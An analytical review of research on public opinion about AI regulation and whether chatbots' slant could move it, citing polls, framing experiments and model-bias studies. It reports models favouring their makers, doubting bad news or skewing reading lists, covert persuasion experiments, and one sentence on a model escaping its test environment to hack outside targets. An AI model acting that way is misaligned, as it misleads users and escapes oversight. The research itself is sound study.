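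These effects may be smaller among ordinary readers. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article, so only the other two groups lost their least patient members. An earlier experiment used one-sentence messages and found much smaller effects. Support for developing AI was 58 per cent with no message, 59 per cent after a favourable one and 55 per cent after an unfavourable one.

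The gap between beliefs about AI and opinions on regulation is even wider in an experiment on AI and the environment. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) had 2,142 Americans read a short favourable text on how AI can save energy, a short unfavourable one comparing AI's electricity use to that of whole countries, or nothing. Whether the text came from a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference.

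On a scale from −100 to 100, the control group averaged 8.5 when asked whether AI would be good for the environment. The favourable text raised this by 20.5 points and the unfavourable one lowered it by 29.4, leaving two similar groups about 50 points apart, on opposite sides of neutral. The unfavourable text raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 5.4 points and the favourable one lowered it by 4.2, leaving the groups less than 10 points apart.

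According to the paper's abstract, positive messages lowered support for regulation, but the evidence for this is weak. The 4.2-point drop was not significant at the 5 per cent level, even on a one-tailed test (p = 0.069). The journalist's version did lower support significantly, by 6.0 points. The unfavourable text's effect was significant on a one-tailed test (p = 0.027) but would narrowly miss significance on a two-tailed one.

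The favourable text did little, even though the control group's support for regulation averaged 42 and could have fallen a long way. A better explanation than lack of room on the scale is that people have many reasons to want AI regulated, including jobs, privacy and children's safety. In Zaller and Feldman's terms, a text about electricity changes one consideration but not the others.

Brodeur and colleagues also asked about a far more obscure policy, government subsidies for heating and cooling systems that use AI. The favourable text raised support for these subsidies by 15.4 points, more than three times its effect on regulation. We'd expect this if people hold weaker opinions on specific, unfamiliar policies. But the text was about saving energy in buildings, which was also the purpose of the subsidies, so the close match between message and question could explain the whole difference.

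### Human-like language and a "Doomsday" packet

Critics of AI coverage often object to phrases like "how they think", which describe AI systems as if they were people. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such wording changes opinions. The researchers edited seven or eight pages of explanatory articles about chatbots or recommendation systems into two versions, one that described AI in human terms and one that didn't. Participants answered questions before and after reading. The final sample was 815 people, after the researchers removed those who failed a reading test.

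The wording had little or no effect. Hou and colleagues tested this with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For 12 of 13 outcomes, the data fitted "no difference" better than "some difference", and the result for the other outcome was inconclusive.

To check that their method could detect a change, the researchers gave 97 of the 815 participants a "Doomsday" packet of articles on catastrophic risks from AI instead. These readers came to see AI's effect on society as less positive and had less faith in safety testing. The data were about 147,000 times as likely if views on AI's effect had changed as if they hadn't, and about 37 times as likely if faith in safety testing had changed as if it hadn't.

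The result on society is more convincing because participants answered the same question in both surveys. The questions about safety testing differed between the two surveys and came in a fixed order, so participants may have expressed more doubt simply because of the second set of questions. Hou and colleagues also compared the Doomsday readers' answers only with their own earlier ones, although four other groups took the same surveys and could have served as a comparison.

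The evidence suggested little or no shift in how much responsibility readers assigned to developers when AI caused harm, or in whether they expected AI to replace human workers. The results were inconclusive on whether readers' views changed about humans losing control of AI, a central theme of arguments about catastrophic risk.

Opinion on that kind of risk shifted more after a public event at Harvard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of the risk to humanity from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 per cent after a talk and a two-sided conversation. People who already knew more about the subject tended to move less (a correlation of −0.38). That fits the argument about emerging issues, although they may also have arrived with higher estimates and had less room to move. The audience had chosen to attend,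 and there was no comparison group.

The opinion research firm Engagious ran focus groups with conservatives and liberals in July and August 2026. In the first round, warnings from the heads of AI companies did not convince conservatives that AI could be catastrophic. In the second, the firm replaced the warnings with an account of a real incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked outside targets, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes the effect as sizable but gives no figures. It also reports that people in the first round supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If this holds more widely, changing people's minds about the danger may have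 little effect on their support for such policies.

None of these messages came from a chatbot, so the experiments suggest how a chatbot's slant on AI could affect public opinion, but they don't show whether chatbots have such a slant.

### How stable support for regulation is

Annenberg surveyed Americans in February and March 2026 and again in June and July, and 1,241 people took part both times. The share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65 to 68 per cent, a change well within the margin of error.

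Overall opinion can look stable even when individuals change their minds. Converse's respondents often switched sides, but the switches cancelled out and the overall result barely changed. The correlation between people's first and second answers is a better test of whether individual opinions are stable. Annenberg reports a correlation of 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country and 0.55 for building data centres nearby, but none for regulation, where it would be most useful.

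In Converse's model, the correlation between surveys on an evenly split, two-sided question equals the share of people with a fixed opinion, which was about 0.3 for his typical question. The Annenberg correlations are around twice as high, but the comparison is rough because the Annenberg surveys were four months apart instead of two years and their questions offered more than two answers. Answers about AI's impact were nearly as consistent as people's reports of how often they had recently used AI, which correlated at only 0.66.

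Support for regulation is also broad internationally. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. Average agreement that AI requires regulation was well above neutral in all seven countries, and people who knew more about AI agreed more strongly. This suggests that support doesn't come mainly from people who have barely thought about AI.

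The researchers also ran a conjoint experiment, in which people chose between two hypothetical proposals whose features varied at random. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or companies, and worked either nationally or internationally. People chose proposals that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The gaps between governments and companies, and between national and international regulation, were about a quarter of that size.

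In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, which advocates regulation, asked 1,007 likely American voters about federal oversight in eight ways. Support ranged from 59 per cent for national-security testing of the most capable models to 78 per cent for mandatory standards over no regulation. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) presents this as evidence that support survives changes in framing.

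An answer that wins by at least five to two in every version is unlikely to depend on one choice of words. But the eight questions covered different policies, so the poll can't separate the effect of wording from that of content. The institute also wrote all the questions. Its option for mandatory standards mentioned preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control, while the no-regulation option made users responsible for illegal activity. An opponent of regulation might have asked about regulations delaying cures.

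Pollsters with less of a stake in the issue also find majorities, though smaller ones. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found in February that 63 per cent of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64 per cent said it was developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

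### Data centres, from survey answers to votes

Opinion on data centres has been much less stable. Opposition to building them locally rose from 49 to 61 per cent between the two Annenberg surveys, and strong opposition rose from 31 to 44 per cent. People who took both surveys shifted by about the same amount, so a change in who answered doesn't explain the rise.

Ohio had 21 of the 41 data centre measures put to a vote in November, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Some Ohio towns, such as Defiance and Sunbury, banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and others, including Granville and Urbana, banned data centres outright. In an October poll, 71 per cent of Ohioans had favoured a temporary ban on new construction. All seven measures in Illinois also went against data centres, though some were only advisory.

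A vote is better evidence of a real opinion than a survey answer, but these votes were mostly about local effects. Trapnell lists worries about water, electricity, land and noise, and Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, emphasises anger over utility bills and pollution. Someone can vote against a noisy data centre nearby and have no view on safety tests for AI models. Measures also tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, so the results may overstate opposition elsewhere.

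The AI Policy Institute's poll suggests that many opponents of data centres would accept them if they came with rules on AI. A local ban was the choice of 57 per cent when the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, but of only 38 per cent when the alternative included rules on safety, security and job protection.

This 19-point drop could occur without anyone changing their mind, even though it looks like a framing effect. A person who likes regulated data centres best, a ban second and unregulated data centres least would choose the ban in the first question and reject it in the second, because the two questions offer different choices. A chatbot could likewise influence what this person says they want by mentioning only two of the three options.

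Data centres also show how quickly opinion on a new question can have consequences. In early 2026, 26 per cent of Americans were unsure how AI would affect household utility costs. By November, reporters were citing utility costs among the main reasons for the votes. The polls and vote counts cannot show whether chatbots played any part.

### Regulation in general and rules in particular

If people have settled only the general question, they should be less sure about specific ones. The simplest sign is the share who say they don't know. *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), from the campaign group Demand Progress, reports how 2,000 American adults answered both kinds of question in October 2025. The table compares their answers with results from Annenberg and the AI Policy Institute.

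| Question | Leading answer | Other answers | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the government done enough to regulate AI? (Annenberg) | Too little, 68% | About right, 22%; too much, 8% | 1% |
| More oversight or faster progress? (Demand Progress) | More oversight, 54% | Faster progress, 23% | 23% |
| Should people be able to hold AI companies liable? (Demand Progress) | Yes, 59% | Protect companies, 20% | 21% |
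| Should review of the most capable models be required or voluntary? (AI Policy Institute) | Required, 65% | Voluntary, 22% | 13% |
| May states regulate AI? (AI Policy Institute) | Until Congress acts, 50% | Set their own rules, 20%; no, 16% | 14% |
| Should federal or state government take the lead? (Annenberg) | Federal, 52% | State, 15% | 33% |

People were about as sure of their answer on liability as they were about the general choice between oversight and speed. In Britain, 64 per cent told the polling firm YouGov that companies should be legally liable for damage their AI causes. But the Demand Progress question was loaded, because the option that protected companies gave the example of an AI service helping someone build a biological or chemical weapon, which few people would want to excuse.

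The closest results on licensing come from Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (July 2026), a poll of 1,690 adults. It found that 89 per cent supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80 per cent supported federal authority to block a risky one. A licensing system would combine the two, but support might fall once people heard the questions it would raise about cost, delay and which companies could afford to apply.

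Pollsters have rarely asked about open weights. An older poll, the AI Policy Institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, found that 65 per cent of respondents thought keeping AI away from bad actors mattered more than giving everyone its benefits. Open weights involve that trade-off, but they also affect competition, research and privacy, which respondents might never have considered. Of the three specific issues, open weights looks most like an emerging one, mainly because there is so little sign that the public has discussed it.

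People are most clearly unsure about who should regulate AI. A third of Americans could not say whether federal or state government should take the lead. Some of this may come from how Annenberg presented the answer options, since almost nobody was unsure whether the government had done too little. But in the seven-country experiment, Americans also had no clear preference between national and international regulation, and respondents across all seven countries had none between government and company control of AI at work.

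Firm opinions on both sides can also average out to a small preference. If half the public strongly wanted international rules and half strongly opposed them, the average would be zero, yet a persuasive message might change nobody's mind. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who generally favour international cooperation preferred international AI rules more strongly, so some of these answers rest on older beliefs.

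A low share of "unsure" answers does not prove that opinions are firm. People readily gave opinions about nanotechnology after reading two sentences on it. Something similar may have happened in a February 2026 survey by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. It asked whether AI companies should be allowed to restrict how their technology is used, for instance in autonomous weapons, or should have to give the military full access. More than eight in ten people chose a side, with 53 per cent for the companies and 29 per cent for the military. Yet 56 per cent had heard little or nothing about the dispute between Anthropic and the US government over this issue, according to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026).

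Trade-offs also weaken the consensus. In a September Politico poll, 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but people were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) also describes people as wanting stronger oversight but conflicted about how far it should go. A chatbot that mentioned or omitted a rule's downsides could influence opinion more than one that argued for or against regulation in general.

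Conservatives in the Engagious focus groups distrusted "more regulation" but were more receptive to specific measures, such as requiring companies to be able to shut down their AI in a crisis. The word "regulation" brings up their existing opinions about bureaucracy, while the shutdown requirement doesn't.

No experiment has yet directly measured whether opinions on specific AI policies are easier to influence than opinions on AI regulation in general. Researchers would need to give people similar arguments for more regulation in general and for a specific policy, such as a rule on open weights, with a control group for each.

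### Whether party lines are forming

Party cues could make opinions on AI policy harder to shift, just as party labels weakened the framing effect among Druckman's students. State lawmakers had few such cues at first. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found broad early support for regulation in both parties, even for its more controversial kinds, and attributed this partly to the lack of established party cues and settled coalitions.

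Pew's surveys suggest that the public is starting to divide on some questions. The table shows the share of people in each party, including those who lean towards it, who have little or no confidence in the government or in companies.

| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
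| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

The change in the first row probably has more to do with the presidency than with AI. A Democrat was president in 2024 and a Republican in 2026, and people tend to trust a government run by their own side. The same problem affects Annenberg's question about whether the government has done too little. Eighty per cent of Democrats and 58 per cent of Republicans said yes, but a Democrat who says yes may be criticising Donald Trump, and a Republican who wants stricter rules may hesitate to criticise him.

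The second row is harder to dismiss because it doesn't mention the government. The parties were one point apart on AI companies in 2024 and 12 points apart in 2026. The Washington Times (2026) describes a similar split in a survey of corporate reputations. Democrats may now associate AI companies with an administration that has promoted them. If so, the gap could close or reverse under another president.

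The parties remain much closer on the rules themselves. The AI Policy Institute found that 82 per cent of Democrats and 77 per cent of Republicans preferred mandatory standards to no regulation. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a wider gap, but majorities of both parties still wanted more regulation, at 74 per cent of Democrats and 61 per cent of Republicans. Few Americans in the October poll by the Associated Press and NORC thought either party was better at handling AI. Most people therefore can't yet use their party's position to decide what they think about licensing or liability.

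A party line could develop on competition with China. Trump has opposed slowing AI down because China might gain an advantage, and in the Politico poll his voters were especially likely to put keeping America's lead first. Some conservative men in the Engagious focus groups also worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did. But most of those men supported a binding international agreement, which suggests that the same worry can lead people to support different policies.

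## What AI systems say about AI and about their makers

The company behind a chatbot has an obvious stake in what people think of AI policy, unlike an issue such as covenant marriage. A licensing rule or a liability law could cost the company money, and a voter who wants to understand either one can ask the company's own chatbot. The answer might lean towards AI in general or towards the company. Researchers have found signs of both leanings in systems that nobody has told to take a side, but mostly on questions other than policy.

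### Careers, salaries and degrees

Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, ran three experiments on 11 models. In the first, they used 100 requests for the five best options in investment, study, careers or start-ups. AI appeared in 75 per cent of the lists and usually ranked first when it did. It was in nearly every list of things to study and in 41 per cent of the investment lists.

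Nobody knows how often AI should appear on such a list, so Trabelsi and colleagues call the result prominence rather than bias. The wording of their requests may also have favored AI, because every request asked for the current top or most promising options.

The second experiment checked the models' salary estimates against official American records of standard pay. The researchers matched 1,002 AI jobs from the records with 1,002 others in the same occupation, state, industry and wage level. The models' estimates were 11.0 per cent too high for the AI jobs and 3.5 per cent too high for the others. For 495 pairs, the researchers then swapped the two job titles and left every other detail alone. The AI title raised the estimate by 10.2 per cent.

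Some of that increase was justified, since the AI jobs in these pairs paid 2.7 per cent more. The models overestimated the relative pay of the AI jobs by about 7 per cent (1.102 / 1.027 ≈ 1.073). But the swap replaced the whole job title, not just the word "AI", so some titles could have raised the estimate because they also sounded more senior.

In the third experiment, the models estimated how many degrees and other credentials a university programme had awarded in a year. They overestimated AI programmes by 28 per cent more than similar programmes in computer science, cybersecurity and other computing subjects. This gap makes it less likely that the models simply overrate anything high-tech. Its size is uncertain because about a third of the programmes had awarded nothing that year, and the gap fell to 15 per cent among programmes with a record from the year before.

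All 11 models leaned towards AI on both salaries and degrees. They answered without web search and with little or no step-by-step reasoning, so people who use a chatbot that searches the web and reasons step by step may get better estimates.

I doubt these results are a good stand-in for slant on AI policy. Someone who thinks AI will transform the economy can treat that as a reason for strict rules or for none. Even two measures of political slant can disagree. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) found that models leaned left on a Swiss political questionnaire, but their answers didn't predict how they voted on 48 real Swiss referendums. Since answers to policy questions didn't predict votes on policy, salary estimates probably won't either.

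### Bad news about the maker

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models play down their own makers' controversies. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies, mainly from the *New York Times* and Hacker News, a site where programmers share links. They gave the stories to 21 models, three from each company, with 25 different requests, such as to summarize the story, judge whether its author was fair, or advise on whether to cancel a subscription or leave a job at the company.

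Other AI models judged the answers from 1 to 5 for tone, substance and completeness. Some stories are worse than others, and some models answer more favourably about every company, so Finke and Casper adjusted for the story, the model, the request and the judge. The remaining difference is partiality, or how much more favourably a company's models treated its own bad news than other companies' bad news. It could range from −1 to +1, where +1 would mean the best possible scores on the company's own stories and the worst possible on everyone else's. The last column converts it to points on the judges' scale.

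| Company | Partiality (95% interval) | Points on the 1-to-5 scale |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | +0.148 (0.135 to 0.161) | +0.59 |
| DeepSeek | +0.082 (0.065 to 0.099) | +0.33 |
| Anthropic | +0.047 (0.031 to 0.064) | +0.19 |
| OpenAI | +0.036 (0.023 to 0.048) | +0.14 |
| Alibaba | +0.004 (−0.015 to 0.022) | +0.02 |
| Meta | −0.003 (−0.017 to 0.012) | −0.01 |
| Google | −0.011 (−0.025 to 0.002) | −0.04 |

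The top four results are far too strong to be chance, but most of the effects are small. Nobody could spot an effect of a seventh of a point in a single answer from an OpenAI model, and Finke and Casper needed thousands of answers to find it.

The judges showed no favouritism towards their own makers, and the results barely changed when the researchers allowed for stories that broke after a model's training data ended. But partiality is a relative measure, so a company's models could get a positive score either because they are too favourable to it or because its rivals' models are too critical of it. The experiment doesn't show which.

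Some answers suggest that a model can soften bad news without praising anyone, by questioning whether the story is real. A keyword search found possible doubts of this kind in 22 per cent of the Anthropic models' answers about Anthropic and 9 per cent of their answers about other companies. Two of these models also sometimes told the user that Anthropic had made them and that this was a reason to be sceptical. Finke and Casper found no other model that did this.

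Two of the 25 requests were about policy. One asked whether the story was a reason to regulate the company more, and the other asked how regulators should respond. After reading that OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of improperly harvesting its data, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered that the allegation alone didn't justify more regulation of DeepSeek. Finke and Casper chose this example because it was unusually favourable. Their main results combine these two requests with the other 23, so the partiality scores don't measure how partial the models are on regulation specifically.

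The newest model from each of the four partial companies was also the least partial, but I wouldn't rely on this as a sign that the problem is fading. GPT-5.5 scored 0.031 and the much older GPT-4o scored 0.032, while two of the three xAI models tied at 0.130. DeepSeek's newest and oldest models both scored far lower than the one released just before the newest. Newer models may also be better at recognising a test, which could lower their scores.

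### When the question isn't about the company

A person reading about a scandal at OpenAI might think to discount what ChatGPT tells them, but they have less reason to do so when the company comes up only in passing. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had users mention that they were thinking of investing in a particular AI company, then ask how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years. The estimate shouldn't depend on which company the user names.

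Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was a competitor. OpenAI's models showed no such difference, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. Some models may have taken the question to be about whether the company was a good investment. But in another version, the user asked whether any company would reach human-level AI with language models, and the company's name appeared only as a tag in a quoted tweet. Two Claude models still favoured Anthropic in that version, and Gemini again leaned against Google.

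Another test is closer to how a chatbot might inform someone about policy. The user had an interesting job at one company and a better-paid but duller offer from another. They asked only for research papers on how much interesting work matters, with two-sentence summaries. One paper Claude Fable 5 cited was about how employees can reshape a dull job, which is a reason to take the offer. It cited this paper in 50 per cent of answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15 per cent when the user already worked at Anthropic. It also described the paper as more favourable to leaving when the offer came from Anthropic.

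The user could check that the paper exists and still get a lopsided reading list. Someone who asks for the main studies on whether AI developers should be liable for harm could also get a lopsided list. An AI system can shift emphasis this way without making false claims, and users can't detect the shift from a single answer.

Most models in the job test mentioned a possible bias less than 1 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5 was the exception, mentioning one in about 55 per cent of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic.

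OpenAI's models were slightly partial in Finke and Casper's test but neutral on the bubble and the job offer, so a model's slant can depend on the question. Anthropic's models favoured Anthropic in all these tests, while Google's models didn't favour Google in any of them. Betley and colleagues warn against using their results to rank companies, because they developed most of the tests on Claude models and so were more likely to find Claude's biases than those of other models.

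### Innocent explanations

None of these studies shows that a company intended its models to favour it. Finke and Casper consider that possibility, but also suggest that the bias could come from training a model on employees' writing, which probably describes the company positively. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude should be quite cautious about actions that would harm Anthropic's reputation or finances. This covers harm from Claude's own conduct, but a model could apply it too broadly and be too lenient towards Anthropic when discussing news about the company. More worryingly, a model might have developed a goal of protecting its maker that nobody intended.

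Google's, Meta's and Alibaba's models showed no partiality toward their makers. This suggests that a company can train a model on the internet, give it a name and release it without causing it to favor the company.

A general lean towards AI is easier to explain. Trabelsi and colleagues point out that public discussion links AI with growth and innovation, and that the people who rate answers during training may prefer ambitious ones. Political slant may arise at a similar stage. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared three models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The models mostly gave answers near the political centre before this training and answered much more like strong Democrats afterwards. Running the salary test on the same pairs of models would show whether this training also introduces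 a preference for AI.

Some apparent slant may come from a general tendency to agree or disagree, whatever the subject. *MillStone* (2025) found that every model it tested in full took the "pro" side of controversial questions more often than the "con" side, up to 79 per cent of the time. A model with this tendency might agree both that AI developers should need a licence and that they should be free to release open weights. Barmettler found nearly the opposite in two models, which voted No on 83 to 94 per cent of the Swiss referendums, whether the proposal was progressive or conservative. Such models might reject both a new licensing law and a later proposal to repeal it.

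Researchers testing for slant on AI policy therefore have to ask each question in both directions. They also have no equivalent of the pay records to check answers against, because nobody can look up the correct view on licensing. When testing for slant towards a model's maker, they can avoid this problem by swapping one company's name for another, as Betley and colleagues did. Slant towards the whole industry is harder to detect, though researchers could compare a model's answers on liability for AI with its answers on liability for drugs or aircraft.

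The cause of a slant matters more to people trying to fix it than to people reading the answer, who get the same emphasis whatever the cause.

### Suggestions in the middle of a sentence

In the cases described so far, the user asked an AI for something. An Ohio resident writing to the town council about a data centre might not ask an AI anything, but the email program may still suggest how to finish the sentences.

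In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), people wrote with help from GPT-3 about whether social media is good for society. More than 1,500 people took part, according to *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023). Those whose assistant favoured one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph supporting that side, and more likely to hold that opinion afterwards.

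*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two more experiments that the group then ran, with 2,582 people in total. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote alone. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing, and could accept them by pressing tab. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without help.

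People who saw the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's side on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of the suggested text. People who already opposed testing were presumably the most likely to refuse the suggestions, which makes the shift in this group harder to dismiss.

The suggestions also had more effect than the list. In Zaller and Feldman's account, both should bring the same considerations to mind, so writing alongside the AI seems to add to the effect. People may infer their opinions from what they have just written, or adjust them to match it. The experiments weren't designed to tell these explanations apart.

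The second experiment used GPT-4 and four topics: the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had measured the 1,097 participants' opinions weeks earlier, which makes it less likely that people were just trying to give consistent answers. Participants who saw biased suggestions shifted towards the AI's position, while the control group's opinions didn't change.

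Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of people who had help from a biased AI called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Most denied that the assistant had influenced them. The researchers told some people before they wrote that the AI would be biased and told others afterwards that it had been, but "nothing helped," Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

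Other research on warnings is mixed. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* tested messages on four policies, including geoengineering and pay for college athletes, and found that an AI label made the messages no less persuasive. But *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a short warning helped people who were about to talk with an AI that would try to change their views. Warnings may do less against writing suggestions because an accepted suggestion becomes part of the person's own sentence, while a person in a conversation can see which words are the AI's and argue with them. If so, a chatbot's disclosure of a conflict of interest might make its users more careful, but the same notice in an email program that suggests text might not.

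These experiments show one way slant could reach people who never asked for an opinion, but not how much reaches them in practice. The researchers chose the bias, kept it consistent, and measured opinions soon after the writing. Most of the topics were old controversies, so the effect isn't limited to emerging issues.

### No study yet connects slant to opinions on AI policy

No study has shown that the slant of an unmodified AI system changes what people think about AI policy. The closest evidence comes from experiments that each test only part of that claim.

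Aldahoul and colleagues tested unmodified systems on general American policy issues. A model told to argue for one side moved opinions by more than 10 percentage points compared with an uninstructed model. When the model had no such instruction, people didn't detectably move towards its usual position, and the researchers could rule out the smallest effect they had decided in advance to count as meaningful. This result is the best reason to doubt that ordinary slant matters much in a single conversation.

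Two other results point the other way. GPT-4o's default history summaries left readers very slightly more liberal than Wikipedia's did. And in *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), 16 of 66 people who favoured neither Biden nor Trump moved towards Biden after talking with a language model that had not been instructed to favour him, while two moved towards Trump. But the study compared people's views before and after the conversation, and some might have moved anyway.

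Hewitt and colleagues studied opinions on 65 policy proposals, 34 of which were about chatbots, covering questions such as how human-like they should be and which sources they should use. People discussed a set of proposals with one of six ordinary models or, as a control, talked with it about travel. About 44 per cent of those who discussed the chatbot proposals felt that the conversation had changed their views. Their answers moved by an average of 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 0.9 for established political issues such as taxes and energy.

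We'd expect that difference if people hold weaker opinions about chatbots. But the averages count movement in either direction, so they would also be higher if people's answers about chatbots were less stable, as Converse's work suggests they might be.

The changes tended to go the same way as in earlier events where members of the public had read balanced material, questioned experts and discussed the proposals with one another. Hewitt and colleagues reasonably take this as a good sign. They also found no reliable differences between the six models, each from a different company, which is some evidence that slant towards a maker did not have a strong effect. But only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the study could easily have missed small differences. And if all six models shared a slant towards AI, comparing them would not reveal it.

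Open weights would be a good subject for testing directly whether chatbots favour their makers. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and Anthropic does not, so if each chatbot favours its maker, people who ask DeepSeek's about restricting open weights and people who ask Anthropic's should change their opinions in opposite directions. A third group could read a briefing that both supporters and opponents of restrictions had approved, which would show whether the two chatbots also have a bias in common.

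## Eight weeks of covert persuasion: how much reaches people in ordinary use

In almost every experiment described so far, researchers decided what people would read or talk about. People who use a chatbot at home decide for themselves, and a chatbot's slant on companion apps or open weights can't affect someone who never brings up those topics.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports an eight-week field experiment that comes much closer to ordinary use. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group's chatbot argued against each person's existing view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, but one of them then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to change their minds.

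Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the 0.36 shift from the single overt conversation. On a question with two possible answers, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. In an experiment of this size, an effect of 0.034 is hard to distinguish from zero but easy to distinguish from 0.36.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. The experiment is the strongest evidence so far against using laboratory effects to predict real influence. It also counts against Karell's suggestion that small effects might add up over many uses of a chatbot, since they barely added up over eight weeks.

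### How much of the gap low exposure explains

The overt conversation was entirely about the policy, while the covert arguments reached only people who happened to bring it up. The average covert effect therefore equals the share of people who did so multiplied by the average effect on them. The table shows how large the effect on them must have been for different shares.

| Share of people with whom the policy came up | Effect on them that would give 0.034 overall | Compared with the overt conversation |
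|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.36 | about the same |
| 25% | 0.14 | 38% as large |
| 50% | 0.07 | 19% as large |
| 100% | 0.034 | 9% as large |

If the policy came up in conversation for about one person in eleven, covert persuasion could have been as strong as an overt conversation, and low exposure would explain the whole gap. If it came up for everyone, the covert arguments must have been far weaker. The two averages are consistent with either explanation or a mixture of both.

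A person who mentions a policy in passing gives a chatbot little room to argue. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested several versions of an AI that tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Belief fell by only 3.8 points when the AI could not use evidence or reasoned counterargument, compared with 13.8 points for a version that made about 18 factual claims per conversation. Cutting the number of claims from 26 to 18 did not detectably weaken the effect, but a chatbot's passing remark about economic policy would probably contain far fewer.

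Secrecy is a less obvious explanation. If people resist a chatbot when they know it is meant to persuade them, the covert chatbot should have had an advantage. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people in the UK, found that disclosing the intent to persuade made a chatbot less persuasive, while *Just the Facts* found no detectable difference. Neither result suggests that openness made Kalla's overt conversation more effective.

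But a chatbot that has to hide its aim may also argue more gently. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose products with help from a chatbot that promoted sponsored ones. About 61 per cent picked a sponsored product when the chatbot could promote them freely. With a warning and product labels, the figure was 55.5 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Telling the chatbot to conceal its intent lowered it to 40.7 per cent. Such restraint could explain part of Kalla's gap, but not a tenfold difference by itself.

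### New issues, and the people who ask about them

Emerging issues may come up in conversation even less often than economic policy. People tend to ask chatbots about their own lives. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and gave some of them up to five minutes to talk with an AI about inflation and what it meant for their spending and saving. Most of them asked about their household budgets. A father worried about his daughter's companion app will probably ask whether it is safe for her, not whether the law should set an age limit, so a slant on age limits would have little chance to affect him.

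On the other hand, someone who asks about a new issue chooses to read about it. The woman who asked whether the government should regulate AI companions got a whole reply on the subject. Her conversation was as focused as those in Kalla's overt group, though nobody told her the reply was slanted. The ranked-choice voting experiment studied people seeking information in this way, and the slant strongly affected their attitudes.

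The average effect could also be small even if the effect on the people who matter most to the outcome is large. If 2 per cent of users ask about a ballot question and slanted answers move each of them by 15 points, the average shift across all users is 0.3 points. Those 2 per cent may be unusually likely to vote on the question.

Kalla's experiment is a good test of whether a hidden slant on one policy changes average opinion among ordinary users within two months. The slant barely changed it. The design could also help measure the effect on people who raise the policy themselves. The covert and unmodified chatbots should behave alike until the policy first comes up, so the people who raise it in each group should be similar. Comparing their later opinions would be fair, although there might be too few of them for a precise estimate.

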